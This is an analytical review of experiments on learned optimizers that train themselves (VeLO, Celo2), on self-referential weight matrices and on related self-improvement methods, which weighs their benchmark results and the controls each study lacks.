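The population ran for 10 days on a cluster of 500,000 CPU cores, which comes to about 120 million core-hours if every core ran throughout. It produced ten optimizers, so each took about 12 million core-hours. Training the 2020 optimizer with Adam took about 44 million. Self-training therefore used nearly three times as much compute in total, but only about a quarter as much per optimizer. Neither ratio shows which outer-optimizer is more efficient, because the two projects differed in too many other ways.

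Metz and colleagues report no run in which Adam trained the same ten optimizers with the same competition and computing time. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the result came from self-application. It would have doubled the speed if Adam had needed twenty days to reach the same score, but slowed the process down if Adam had needed only five.

Their claim of a positive feedback loop has some support. Random optimizers make poor outer-optimizers, so the later speed must be partly due to their improvement. But a training curve that starts flat and then falls steeply doesn't show how much, because ordinary training under a fixed rule can produce the same shape. To help test this, the group could have added a second control by copying the population halfway through, freezing the copies, and using them as outer-optimizers for the rest of training. If progress had continued at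 the same pace, the feedback was no longer adding anything.

The 2020 result is a reason to doubt that self-application saved time. A finished learned optimizer in that experiment was only about as good as tuned Adam at training other optimizers. If the same was true in 2021, the population took days to become about as good as Adam, which could have been used from the start.

None of this counts against the paper's main claim that learned optimizers can train themselves from scratch with no hand-written update rule at any level. The run shows that this can be done, at least once and with a great deal of compute. But it covered only one population, and it gives drafters no usable estimate of how fast such a loop speeds up.

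### VeLO and the attempt to train its own successor

A year later, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a learned optimizer on a far larger scale. Their optimizer, VeLO ("versatile learned optimizer"), trained every model in its main benchmark faster than Adam with a tuned step size. However, the group went back to Adam for the outer training of VeLO itself, which took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

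People also kept changing the run during training. They moved to larger tasks when VeLO began to overfit the small ones, and to longer inner runs when it did poorly on long training. At one point it started to diverge on the evaluation tasks, so they went back to an earlier version and doubled the number of tasks in each update. They describe the process as ad hoc and hard to replicate.

Still, VeLO's developers hoped it could train other learned optimizers, so they added a family of such tasks to its outer training. In these tasks, VeLO trained small learned optimizers or just tuned the settings of Adam or plain gradient descent. About 8% of all its tasks also used gradients from evolution strategies, the noisy kind that outer training depends on.

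The practice tasks were far smaller than VeLO's own outer training. In them, optimizers trained small image classifiers for 1 to 100 inner steps, and each update used 1 to 8 runs. VeLO's outer training used inner runs of 200 to 200,000 steps and tens of thousands of tasks per update.

Realistic practice takes a lot of computation because every step of training a learned optimizer requires its own inner training. On an ordinary task, a training run of 10,000 steps requires 10,000 gradients. When the task is to train a learned optimizer, with inner runs of 300 steps, as in 2020, and one task per update, the same 10,000 steps require 3 million gradients. Averaging each update over 1,000 tasks would raise that to 3 billion for a single practice run.

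Metz and colleagues then tested VeLO as the outer-optimizer for several other learned optimizers. In the table, "tuned Adam" means Adam with the best step size found in a search, and backpropagation is the usual exact method of computing gradients.

| Optimizer that VeLO trained | Tasks for that optimizer | Result | Compared with tuned Adam as outer-optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small designs from 2019 and 2022, with evolution strategies | Three tests, one task each | Two succeeded, one diverged | As good or better in two |
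| The same designs, with backpropagation | Five tests, one task each | Succeeded, but unstable | As good or better in all five |
| Small design from 2022 | Mixture of four image datasets | Succeeded | About equal |
| VeLO's own design, 32 tasks per update | The same mixture | Diverged | Worse |
| VeLO's own design, 128 tasks per update | The same mixture | More stable | Somewhat worse |
| VeLO's own design, at full scale | VeLO's full range of tasks | Diverged after about 500 updates | No matched run |
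| The 2020 design, at full scale | VeLO's full range of tasks | Kept improving for three days | No matched run |

VeLO can clearly train other learned optimizers to some extent. The first three rows compare it with Adam on the same job, as the 2020 experiment did, and cover more than one design. But VeLO's advantage is modest. In the tests with evolution strategies, it did not beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, once the group had tried 1,000 settings for NAdamW.

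The results get worse as the optimizer in training becomes more like VeLO. One possible reason is noise in the gradients. Metz and colleagues tested this on the small mixture by using four times as many tasks per update, and training became much more stable. Another possible reason is VeLO's design, in which the upper network generates the weights of the lower one instead of just sending it messages. This makes the effects of different weights multiply, and none of the practice tasks had prepared VeLO for that. The full-scale tests fit this explanation, since VeLO could train the 2020 design, which lacks this feature, but could not train its own.

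The full-scale tests used about 4,000 machines. The attempt to retrain VeLO's own design ran for 1.2 days before diverging, and by then the new optimizer had matched tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks. The new version of the 2020 design reached the same level, and neither did better. Metz and colleagues say the expense kept them from studying this setting carefully.

It isn't certain that VeLO's weakness as an outer-optimizer caused the divergence. The full-scale test used 20,480 tasks per update. VeLO's original run, with Adam as the outer-optimizer, used 131,072 in the first phase and 40,960 in the second, and the second phase ran into divergence until people intervened and doubled the number. So Adam also had trouble with twice as many tasks per update as the full-scale test, although the tasks were not exactly the same. To tell whether the cause was VeLO or the small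 number of tasks, the group would have had to repeat the failed test with Adam, and they report no such run. This test comes closest to real self-improvement but, like its counterpart in 2021, it has no control.

They concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". They judged that the optimizers from the 2020 and 2021 experiments were not reliable enough to take over outer training completely, and said they knew of no successful equivalent of self-hosting compilers in machine learning. By contrast, in 2021 Metz and colleagues had presented "one of the first machine learning systems which accelerates its own learning".

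The group had raised its standard, which explains part of the difference. In 2021 the loop only had to produce good optimizers without using Adam. By 2022 the group wanted a learned optimizer that could replace Adam in its own research, and VeLO could not yet train another VeLO.

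## Benchmark comparisons: how much learned optimizers gain

VeLO was built mainly to train ordinary models, but its performance on them also matters for self-application. An optimizer that improves itself changes the pace of AI development only if better optimizers make training noticeably cheaper or the resulting models noticeably better.

### VeLO's speed-up and what it cost

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. They ran VeLO for 10,000 steps on each task and calculated how many steps Adam would need to reach the same loss. Adam used the best of 15 learning rates for each task, while VeLO ran once without tuning. Adam needed more steps on every task, with over four times as many on about half of them and over sixteen times as many on about one in seven.

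An optimizer's advantage looks bigger when measured by steps saved than by the difference in loss, because training curves flatten out. Suppose the loss shrinks in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1. An optimizer that reaches the same loss as another in a quarter of the steps would then have a loss only 13% lower after the same number of steps.

VeLO also takes longer to compute each update than simpler rules do. Per weight, it takes about 46 times as long as plain gradient descent. This may matter little in a very large training run, where the optimizer accounts for only a small part of each chip's work. For PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights spread over 3,072 chips, Metz and colleagues estimate that VeLO would add about 0.3 seconds to a 17.6-second step, or roughly 2%. In practice they saw overheads ranging from minimal to twice the training time,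 which they attribute mostly to inefficient implementations. If the overhead doubles the time per step, a run that needs a quarter as many steps takes half as long.

VeLO's outer training took about 4,000 TPU-months, which Moudgil and colleagues put at around ten times the compute used for GPT-3. That much compute is justified only if VeLO works well on models it has never seen. It did so on smaller models but fell behind hand-written rules above roughly 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, training was unstable and VeLO did worse than untuned Adafactor, a hand-written rule, even with batches four times as large.

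VeLO also did poorly on long runs. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, 46,000 steps of VeLO beat 184,000 steps of the hand-tuned baseline. At 200,000 steps or more, VeLO did worse than the baseline and worse than in its shorter runs. Its outer training had included no inner runs longer than 200,000 steps and only a few models as large as 25 million weights. So VeLO was weakest on large models and long runs, where saving training steps would be most valuable.

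### How the baseline changes the verdict

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO independently on four workloads from AlgoPerf, the MLCommons optimizer benchmark: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying photographs and predicting properties of molecules. To set a target for each workload, they ran every optimizer for the full time budget and compared their results at the 75% mark. They used the best optimizer's median result as the target and scored each optimizer by how soon it reached that target. They set separate targets for the training data and for validation data, which the model had not trained on.

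The table sets their results beside those of VeLO's developers.

| Test | Hand-written rules and their tuning | Result for VeLO |
|---|---|---|
| 83 small tasks | Adam, best of 15 step sizes | Faster on all 83 |
| The same 83 tasks | NAdamW, best of 1,000 settings | Better on more than 85% |
| Six MLCommons workloads, training loss | Adam with a step-size schedule, best of 20 settings | As good or better on five |
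| Rezk and colleagues' four workloads, training targets | Five rules at default settings | Reached one in time; Adam reached all four |
| The same four, validation targets | The same five rules | Reached three in time; NAdamW reached two and Adam one |

One reason for the different results is the step-size schedule. Engineers usually shrink the step size towards the end of a run, and VeLO learned to do the same. On the 83 small tasks, Adam's tuning covered only the step size, so part of VeLO's lead there may come from having a schedule. Adam had a schedule in both sets of MLCommons tests, where VeLO's advantage was smaller or absent.

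VeLO's results also depend on the length of the run. Users must set the number of steps in advance, and the loss drops most steeply near the end. In Rezk and colleagues' test, the schedules of Adam and its relatives finished at about 75% of the budget, the point at which the targets were set, while VeLO was still in mid-run. When they set VeLO to finish at 75% too, it reached the advertising training target it had previously missed, but now missed the molecule target. They conclude that VeLO has a setting that needs tuning, contrary to its developers' claim.

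The validation results are harder to interpret. On photographs, VeLO ended with a higher training loss than Adam (0.086 against 0.048) but classified more of the validation images correctly (72.9% against 69.9%). Rezk and colleagues suspect this is partly because VeLO fitted the training data less closely. A run with settings from a hyperparameter search reached 77.5%, so tuning mattered more here than the choice between VeLO and an untuned rule.

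The two groups' results conflict even on individual workloads. The molecule task was the only one of the developers' six on which VeLO lost to Adam, but it was the only one of four in Rezk and colleagues' test on which VeLO reached the lowest training loss. Both groups tested the same VeLO, so the conflict must come from the baselines' settings and how each group ran the test.

Which comparison is fair depends on who does the tuning. Trying 15 step sizes takes 15 training runs, while VeLO needs one. That saving matters to somebody who trains many small models, but much less to a laboratory that tunes on small models and then trains a large one once.

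### Cheaper learned optimizers in 2025 and 2026

Recent learned optimizers take far less compute to train by comparison. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) used 24 GPU-hours for outer training, on four tasks with images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They then ran their optimizer, Celo, three times on each of 17 other tasks, for 2,000 steps per run. They scored each run by dividing the number of steps in Adam's best run by the number Celo needed to match Adam's final loss, or gave it zero if Celo never matched it. After they dropped the top and bottom quarters of the scores, the rest averaged 1.86. A similar average of the ratio of Adam's final loss to Celo's was 1.20, meaning that Adam's loss was typically 20% higher.

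Averages like these can hide failures. A smaller version of VeLO, trained on the same four tasks, averaged 0.81 for speed, but its median was zero, so at least half the time it never matched Adam.

Celo has two parts, a learned update rule and a learned schedule for the step size. Moudgil and colleagues tested the parts separately, again by final loss. The update rule alone scored 0.99, about the same as tuned Adam. Adam's update rule with the learned schedule scored 1.06, and the two learned parts together scored 1.20. The learned update rule therefore helped only when combined with the learned schedule.

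Celo did not scale to large models. Its successor, Celo2, works at a much larger scale, but the user must again set the step size. Muon averages recent gradients, as Adam does, and then adjusts the step for each weight matrix so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest. Celo2 applies the same adjustment to the output of its learned network, which allows an unusually clean comparison between the two. In one test, Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with a version of Muon from the developers of the Kimi language models, keeping everything else the same. On a language model with 124 million weights, the final validation loss was 3.3559 with Celo2 and 3.3564 with Muon. It would take repeated runs to tell a difference that small from chance. Celo2 also stores about five numbers per weight, compared with three for Adam.

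ELO refines the training of learned optimizers. Outer training usually starts every inner run from scratch, so the learned optimizer gets much more training on early steps than on late ones. ELO often resumes from a saved point late in an earlier run instead. It also starts by training the learned optimizer to imitate Adam or Muon, and only gradually rewards it for doing better. AdamW is the outer-optimizer throughout, so ELO depends on hand-written rules both as examples to imitate and to train the learned optimizer.

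With ELO, Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon won at 1.3 billion. On six image-classification comparisons, Celo2 averaged 74.2% accuracy, against 72.9% for AdamW. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* says that its optimizers still generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-written ones, which are still the most widely used.

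Long training runs may be becoming less of an obstacle for learned optimizers. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimizer whose outer training used only 160-step runs, but which still worked on language models for 100,000 steps. But the main comparison is with Adam and plain gradient descent, and leaves out Muon.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

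The strongest result for a learned rule comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues trained a network that takes in an agent's recent predictions, actions and rewards and outputs new targets for the agent's behaviour and predictions. An ordinary gradient method then moves the agent towards those targets. Outer training adjusted the network so that a population of agents earned more reward on 57 Atari video games.

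The resulting rule scored 13.86 on those games, on a scale where 1 is human level. Every earlier rule scored lower, including the one in MuZero, a leading hand-designed system. The new rule also beat several strong methods on games not used in outer training.

This is a much clearer win than any learned optimizer has over Muon, probably in part because the rule controls something different. VeLO and Celo2 control how a model descends a loss that someone else wrote. The rule of Oh and colleagues helps determine what the agent aims at, and therefore which situations it encounters and learns from. But this rule did not train itself, and people chose the games and the rewards.

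### Why the gains have a ceiling

An optimizer like VeLO changes how quickly a given model reaches a given loss, but the model's design, the data and the available compute limit how low the loss can go. Suppose a language model ends training with a loss of 2.5. Of this, 2 is the lowest loss the model could reach on its data at any training speed, and the remaining 0.5 is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.3. An optimizer that doubles the speed of training has the same effect as doubling the number of steps, which cuts the 0.5 to about 0.41. A tenfold speed-up would cut it to 0.25.

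The ceiling can shift somewhat. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and the update rule affects which of them it ends up with, as the photograph workload suggests. The rule can also determine whether training works at all. On one of the 83 small tasks, only VeLO and the heavily tuned NAdamW succeeded. On small language models, VeLO could also use batches up to ten times as large as Adam could before results got worse, which would let more chips work on one model at once. But Metz and colleagues did not see this benefit at 100 million weights.

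### Small savings on many training runs

Even a modest gain may be worth having if everyone uses it. Rezk and colleagues call this the amortization argument, because outer training is done once and every later user benefits. If VeLO saved 5% of the compute on each run, it would make up for the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it after 80,000 TPU-months of other training. Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to train, so at the same saving it would need 90 GPU-hours. If the industry spent $50 billion a year on training (an invented figure), a 5% saving would be worth $2.5 billion a year.

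Whether such savings compound depends on how each one affects the search for the next. Suppose researchers find ten improvements, and each cuts the compute needed for training by 5%. The same compute then allows 1.67 times as much training as before. Now suppose they put the freed compute into the search, and each percentage saving grows in proportion to the amount of training the same compute allows. After ten rounds they can do twice as much training, and in the twentieth round training would need no compute at all, so this assumption can't hold for long. If improvements get harder to find instead, and each saving is half the previous one, the same compute never allows much more than 1.1 times the original amount of training.

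The record so far doesn't show learned optimizers driving their own improvement. Celo2 needed about 650,000 times fewer chip-hours of outer training than VeLO, though on different chips, because people simplified the design, varied the training tasks and left the step size to the user. People also improved the hand-written rules, so a learned optimizer that clearly beats Adam may now only tie with Muon.

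### What a benchmark score leaves out

These benchmarks test an optimizer as a finished product. One of the 17 tasks used to evaluate Celo was training a small learned optimizer, with inner runs of at most 50 steps. That task contributed 3 of the 51 scores, and the trimmed average may have excluded those 3. Even a very good result on the task would only show that Celo trains one generation of optimizers faster than Adam does.

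To find out whether an optimizer gets better at improving itself, researchers would need to have it train a successor, have the successor train another with the same compute, and check whether each generation is a better trainer than the last. They would also need a matched run with Adam, which the 2021 experiment lacked.

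## Architecture experiments: networks that rewrite their own weights

When VeLO or Celo2 trains a network, it changes that network's weights while its own stay fixed. A self-referential weight matrix changes all of its own entries as it performs a task, including the entries that compute the changes. In principle, it could learn a task, learn how to learn better, and then improve how it does that, without a separate optimizer for each level.

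### Reading and writing weights by address

An ordinary network has no access to its own weights, which a fixed rule changes from outside. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a recurrent network that can access its own weights. Each connection has a binary address. A network with 1,000 connections needs ten bits per address, because ten bits allow 1,024 combinations.

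The network also has some special inputs and outputs. One group of inputs shows it its own errors. Ten "analysing" outputs give the address of a connection to read, and that connection's weight then appears at an input called val. Ten "modifying" outputs give the address of a connection to change, and an output called Δ gives the size of the change. At each time step t,

val(t+1) = Σ g(‖ana(t) − adr(w)‖²) × w(t)

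w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) × g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²)

Here adr(w) is the address of weight w, while ana(t) and mod(t) are addresses the network outputs. The double bars measure the distance between two addresses. The function g is close to 1 when the distance is zero and close to 0 otherwise, so the sum over all connections reads a single weight, and the second equation changes a single weight. The connections that feed the analysing and modifying outputs also have addresses, so the network can change how it changes itself. Schmidhuber argues that only time and storage limit how far this can go.

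A network with random weights would make useless changes to itself, so Schmidhuber still needed a training method. He chose gradient descent, which is possible because g is a smooth function. After each training sequence, the method calculates how every initial weight affected the total error, including through the changes the network made to itself along the way. It then adjusts the initial weights. This takes a lot of computation, because the method has to track how each current weight depends on each initial one, which means a million numbers for 1,000 weights. Schmidhuber also warned that gradient descent could get stuck in many places. He called the design a thought experiment and reported no tests.

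### A version that is practical to train

Nearly thirty years later, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a version they could train and test. This version changes a whole column of weights at a time instead of addressing weights one by one.

The starting point was the DeltaNet, an earlier design with a slow and a fast network. For each input, the slow network outputs a key, a value, a query and a rate. The key selects a place in the fast network's weights, the value is what to store there, and the rate sets how far the old content moves towards the new. The query then reads out the answer. The fast network's weights change with each input, but the slow network's weights are fixed after training, so the same input always produces the same key, value, query and rate. A third network could change the slow network's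 weights, but then the third network's weights would be fixed, much like the top step size in Chandra and colleagues' stacks of optimizers.

Irie and colleagues collapse these levels into one matrix, W:

y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

v̄ = W φ(k)

v = W φ(q)

W ← W + σ(β) (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The input is x and the output is y. The key k, the query q and the rate setting β all come from the same matrix, W. The function φ is the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add to one, with the largest number getting the largest share. Multiplying W by these shares gives a weighted average of its columns. The function σ turns β into a rate between 0 and 1. The sign ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other.

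In the first equation, the input selects a column that holds both the output and the instructions for the next change. The key selects a column in the second equation, and the query selects one in the third. The fourth equation moves the key's column towards the query's.

### One step by hand

Suppose the input has two numbers and the output has one. W then has two columns and six rows: one row for the output, two for the key, two for the query and one for β. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the softmax turns the larger number into 1 and the smaller into 0.

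| Entry | Column 1 before | Column 2 | Column 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Key, first number | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Key, second number | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Query, first number | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Query, second number | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| β | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the input selects column 1. The output is 2, the key (6, 0) selects column 1, and the query (0, 6) selects column 2. Since β is 0, the rate σ(β) is 0.5, so column 1 moves halfway to column 2, as the last column of the table shows.

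When the same input arrives again, the output is 6 instead of 2. The key is now (3, 6), which selects column 2, and the query is (6, 3), which selects column 1. The rate has risen to σ(1), or about 0.73, so this time column 2 moves about 73% of the way towards column 1. The first update changed how the network computes the second, which cannot happen in a DeltaNet.

The matrix can change every entry, but it can't set each one independently in a single step. In the example, six numbers from v − v̄ and two from φ(k) determine all twelve changes. Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that some such sharing is unavoidable, because a network with N activations and N² weights has to use the same activations to change many weights.

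### What gradient descent still does

The four equations let the matrix rewrite itself while it runs, but the changes are useful only if the matrix starts with good values. The numbers in the example are arbitrary, so the changes are too. Irie and colleagues find good starting values by gradient descent, with Adam as the outer-optimizer in their image tests. The matrix plays no part in choosing these values, so there is no self-application in the outer loop.

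The changes also don't last. In the game-playing tests, Irie and colleagues discarded them at the end of every episode, and the next episode began from the same starting matrix. An agent could get better at adapting within one game, but any improvement that carried over to the next came from gradient descent.

The matrix also could not modify most of each network. The self-referential layers were part of a larger model with ordinary fixed weights, including a 15-layer vision network in the game tests. In those tests, the parts that produce keys, queries and rates added only about 9,000 trainable weights to a model of 959,000.

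### Tests and controls

The first tests were of few-shot learning, in which a network is given a few labelled examples of new classes and then classifies another image. With five classes at a time, guessing would score 20%. The networks received the examples one at a time, and the self-referential matrix rewrote itself as they arrived. The images came from two datasets, Omniglot (handwritten characters) and Mini-ImageNet (small photographs). In the last four rows of the table, each network received a continuous stream of images from one dataset and then, without warning, from the other. The correct label for each image came one step later.

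| Test (accuracy in %) | Self-referential matrix | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class | 61.4 | 62.7 |
| Omniglot, before a switch to Mini-ImageNet | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, after that switch | 53.3 | 50.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet, before a switch to Omniglot | 53.5 | 50.7 |
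| Omniglot, after that switch | 92.9 | 92.2 |

On a single dataset, self-modification made little difference. Irie and colleagues were satisfied with this result because one matrix had matched a pair of networks, using 3.6 million trainable weights on Mini-ImageNet against the pair's 5.5 million. A method designed for few-shot learning did better than both, with 53.8% and 67.1% on the two Mini-ImageNet tests. Small gaps may mean little, because the published margins of error cover only the choice of test images. Results also varied a lot by chance between training runs, and with many settings some runs never did better than guessing.

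The results with a switch look better for the matrix, and Irie and colleagues take its 53.3% against 50.4% on Mini-ImageNet as a sign of rapid adaptation. But the matrix's lead was almost the same when Mini-ImageNet came first, before any switch: 2.8 points, compared with 2.9 after one. So most of its advantage on Mini-ImageNet cannot come from recovering better when the task changes. On Omniglot, its lead did grow after a switch, from 0.1 to 0.7 points. The matrix may still have been better at learning from a stream that could contain either dataset, which is also a form of adaptation.

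The game tests have the best controls. Irie and colleagues trained agents on six games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, and tested them on levels not used in training. They trained each design three times.

| Agent | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM (a standard recurrent network) | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| The matrix with self-modification removed | 27.0 | 15.3 |
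| The matrix, changes erased at short fixed intervals | 28.5 | 16.1 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Removing self-modification cut the score on unseen levels from 20.0 to 15.3, although the model stayed nearly the same size. Erasing the weight changes at short intervals lowered it almost as much, so the benefit depended on changes that built up over an episode.

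However, the stripped-down version also loses its memory of the episode. Irie and colleagues concede that self-modification is hard to separate from memory, but they chose games that don't require memory, and the LSTM's low score suggests that ordinary memory did not help. The DeltaNet is a more informative comparison because its weights change during an episode by a fixed rule. It closed about 70% of the gap between 15.3 and 20.0. The remaining 1.4 points are the best available estimate of what self-reference contributed, but they are smaller than the standard deviation across runs and test sets, which was about 1.8.

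The gain also came mostly from two of the six games, Bigfish and Starpilot. Agents trained only on Bigfish did about equally well with and without self-modification. When agents had to learn all six games, the self-modifying agent scored 9.0 on unseen Bigfish levels, and the agent without self-modification scored 4.7. This suggests that self-modification helped the agent adjust to whichever game it was playing. It still scored well below the 15.8 that an agent without self-modification reached after training on Bigfish alone.

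The matrix could set its rates anywhere between 0 and 1, but in the games they stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. The rates do not fully describe the weight changes, which also depend on the keys and queries. The matrix ran at 1,700 steps per second, slower than the DeltaNet at 2,300 and the LSTM at 3,500.

These tests measure how well the matrix does its tasks, and Irie and colleagues say they still need to design tasks that specifically measure the ability to self-improve. They also warn that nothing guarantees the matrix's changes will preserve its training objective in the long run. Gradient descent favoured starting matrices whose changes helped during training, and in the games it traced the effects of those changes back over only 50 steps. If the matrix runs for much longer, or on unfamiliar inputs, it keeps rewriting itself by the same equations, with nothing like a Gödel machine's proof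 to check the changes.

### A network with memory can do the same

Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed in 2022 that self-reference adds less than it seems to. They compared it with in-context learning, in which a network's weights stay fixed and it adapts by updating its memory. Large language models do this when they learn a new task from examples in a prompt.

They write a self-referential network as

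φ, y ← g_φ(x)

where φ now stands for all of the network's variables, including its weights. At each step it takes an input x and produces an output y and a new φ. A network with memory is

h, y ← f_θ(h, x)

where the memory h changes and the weights θ do not. For any self-referential network and any starting φ, they show, some network with memory gives exactly the same outputs for every sequence of inputs.

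The proof is by construction. To imitate the six-by-two matrix from the example, a network can hold the twelve entries in its memory and use its fixed weights to carry out the four equations. The imitation then changes how it changes, as the original does. A computer running the original works similarly, since the code for the equations stays fixed and the matrix is data in memory. Conversely, a network with memory is a self-referential network that leaves some of its variables unchanged.

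The usual argument for self-referential weights is that they let a network learn to learn, and then learn to do that better. This also applies to a network with fixed weights, because changes in its memory affect both what it does next and how its memory changes next. So one cannot tell from a network's structure whether it can modify its own learning, and a legal definition based on whether weights change would put systems that behave identically into different categories.

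The result concerns only what the networks can represent. It assumes the imitating network is large enough, and it doesn't show that training would find the right weights. Irie and colleagues point out that a self-referential matrix has far more changing numbers than an ordinary recurrent network with the same number of units. With 128 units, the matrix has on the order of 128², or about 16,000, while the ordinary network has 128. A fully connected recurrent network with one unit for each of the matrix's numbers would have about 270 million weights, though a more efficient imitation could use fewer. Self-reference may therefore get the same behaviour with fewer resources or be easier to train. In the ProcGen comparison, the LSTM had more trainable weights and did worse, which is weak evidence for this.

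### Selection instead of gradient descent

Both kinds of network need good starting values. If gradient descent supplies them, Kirsch and Schmidhuber see no advantage in what a self-referential network can represent. The difference appears when nobody optimizes the starting values at all. Fixed weights would then keep whatever random values they started with, while a self-referential network can replace all of its own. (They mention that random fixed weights might happen to work, but did not try it.)

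Their method, fitness monotonic execution, only selects which networks to run. It starts with a pool of one random self-referential network. In each round, it picks a network from the pool, with better performers more likely to be picked, and runs it for 1,000 steps. The network rewrites itself as it runs, and the rewritten version joins the pool.

Suppose network A earns an average reward of 0.5, and after 1,000 more steps it has turned itself into A′, which earns 0.6. Both stay in the pool, but A′ is more likely to run. If A′ then makes itself worse, the method can go back to an earlier version. Chance events in the task make the copies diverge, so the method does not need to add random changes.

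The tests were small. In one, a two-armed bandit task, one arm always paid 1 and the other paid 0. The method found a network that always chose the right arm after about 40 rounds. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did just as well. In a harder version, the two arms swapped places at random times. The method found networks that switched arms when the reward changed, provided that they received the reward as an input, so in a very simple sense these networks had learned to learn.

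In Cartpole, a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The self-modifying networks improved faster on this task than hill climbing with carefully tuned noise, and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber think this means the method selected good ways of self-modifying as well as good behaviour, which would be recursive self-improvement on a tiny scale.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the networks never got better at changing themselves, but their changes suit this task better than random noise does. One way to test this would be to freeze the parts of the matrix that produce the keys, queries and rates, and let only the part that produces the outputs change. If the frozen version learned just as quickly, the speed would not come from the networks getting better at changing themselves. Kirsch and Schmidhuber report no such run, and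 they describe their experiments as minimal.

They leave open whether selection counts as an outer-optimizer. Their argument against is that an optimizer normally determines how a solution changes, whereas here each network makes its own changes. But the networks start with random weights, which do not favour changes that bring more reward, so at first only selection pushes the networks toward more reward. Hill climbing also consists of variation and selection, and almost everyone would call it an optimizer. Whatever selection is called, its rule belongs to the fixed layer, and the method would not work without it.

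### Undoing changes that don't pay off

The success-story algorithm, Schmidhuber's practical forerunner of the Gödel machine, also selects among changes that a system makes to itself. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) applies it to one system with a single history. At each check, the algorithm compares the average reward per step since the latest surviving change with the average since the change before it. If the average since the latest change is not higher, the algorithm undoes that change and repeats the comparison.

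Suppose a system changes itself at step 400, when it has collected 30 units of reward, and again at step 700, when it has 55. By step 1,000 it has 100. Its average reward per step is then 0.100 since the start, 0.117 since the first change and 0.150 since the second. Each average is higher than the one before it, so the algorithm keeps both changes. Progress then slows, and by step 1,600 the system has 125 units. The averages are now 0.0781, 0.0792 and 0.0778. The last is lower than the one before it, so the algorithm undoes the second change and keeps the first.

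In one experiment, the system could change the way it changed itself. It acted by drawing simple instructions, such as "add" or "multiply", at random from a table of probabilities. One instruction raised a chosen probability by 15%, and the table could change in no other way during learning. The table included the probability of drawing that instruction, so the system could change how often it modified the table. Another instruction let the system postpone the next check on whether to undo its changes, but the system could not alter the rule for undoing them.

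The system had to learn to compute (x + y − z)⁸, working up from x + y through three intermediate functions. It succeeded after about 100 million trials. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. The system made around 500,000 changes to itself, of which only about 200 were still in force at the end. Early on, it raised the frequency of the instruction that changes probabilities, then lowered it again when there was little left to learn.

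This is better evidence than the ProcGen scores of a system adjusting its own learning, because the record shows how often the system modified itself. But the comparison with random search doesn't show how much that adjustment helped. The sequence of easier functions, which people designed, must explain part of the success. Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is hard to tell how far the system used self-modification to learn how to modify itself.

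They did test the undo rule separately, on a maze-solving program that learned from its earlier solutions but did not rewrite its own way of learning. With the rule, the program needed 873,000 steps to finish a series of tasks, compared with 1.82 million without it. By the end, the rule had kept only 6% of the changes.

The rule has weaknesses, though. It evaluates each change on a single history, so a useless change survives if reward happens to rise afterwards for another reason, such as easier tasks. It guarantees nothing about the speed of improvement. And like the Gödel machine's theorem, it holds even for a system that never changes.

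### Continual learning and Google's Hope

*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses self-referential networks that learn their own algorithms for continual learning, or learning new things without losing old ones. Ren and colleagues place it in the same line of work as the 1993 and 2022 matrices.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) starts from the observation that a language model is largely static after training. The model can use what is in its prompt, but nothing in the prompt changes its long-term weights. The paper compares this to a form of amnesia in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

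Behrouz and colleagues propose treating a model and its training as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own stream of data and its own pace. In a Transformer, the standard design for language models, the attention mechanism adapts to every new word, while the other main blocks never change after training. The researchers want to add parts that update at rates between these two extremes. They call adaptation at any level "in-context learning", so by their definition training on the whole dataset is in-context learning with an extremely long context. The running averages in Adam, a common optimizer, also count, as a small memory that learns from gradients.

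This goes further than Kirsch and Schmidhuber's equivalence, because it also removes the sharp line between training a model and using it. The two then differ only in how long a change lasts and whether it passes to a slower level. That still matters in practice, because what a model learns from a prompt disappears with the prompt, whereas a change to its slowest weights affects everything it does afterwards.

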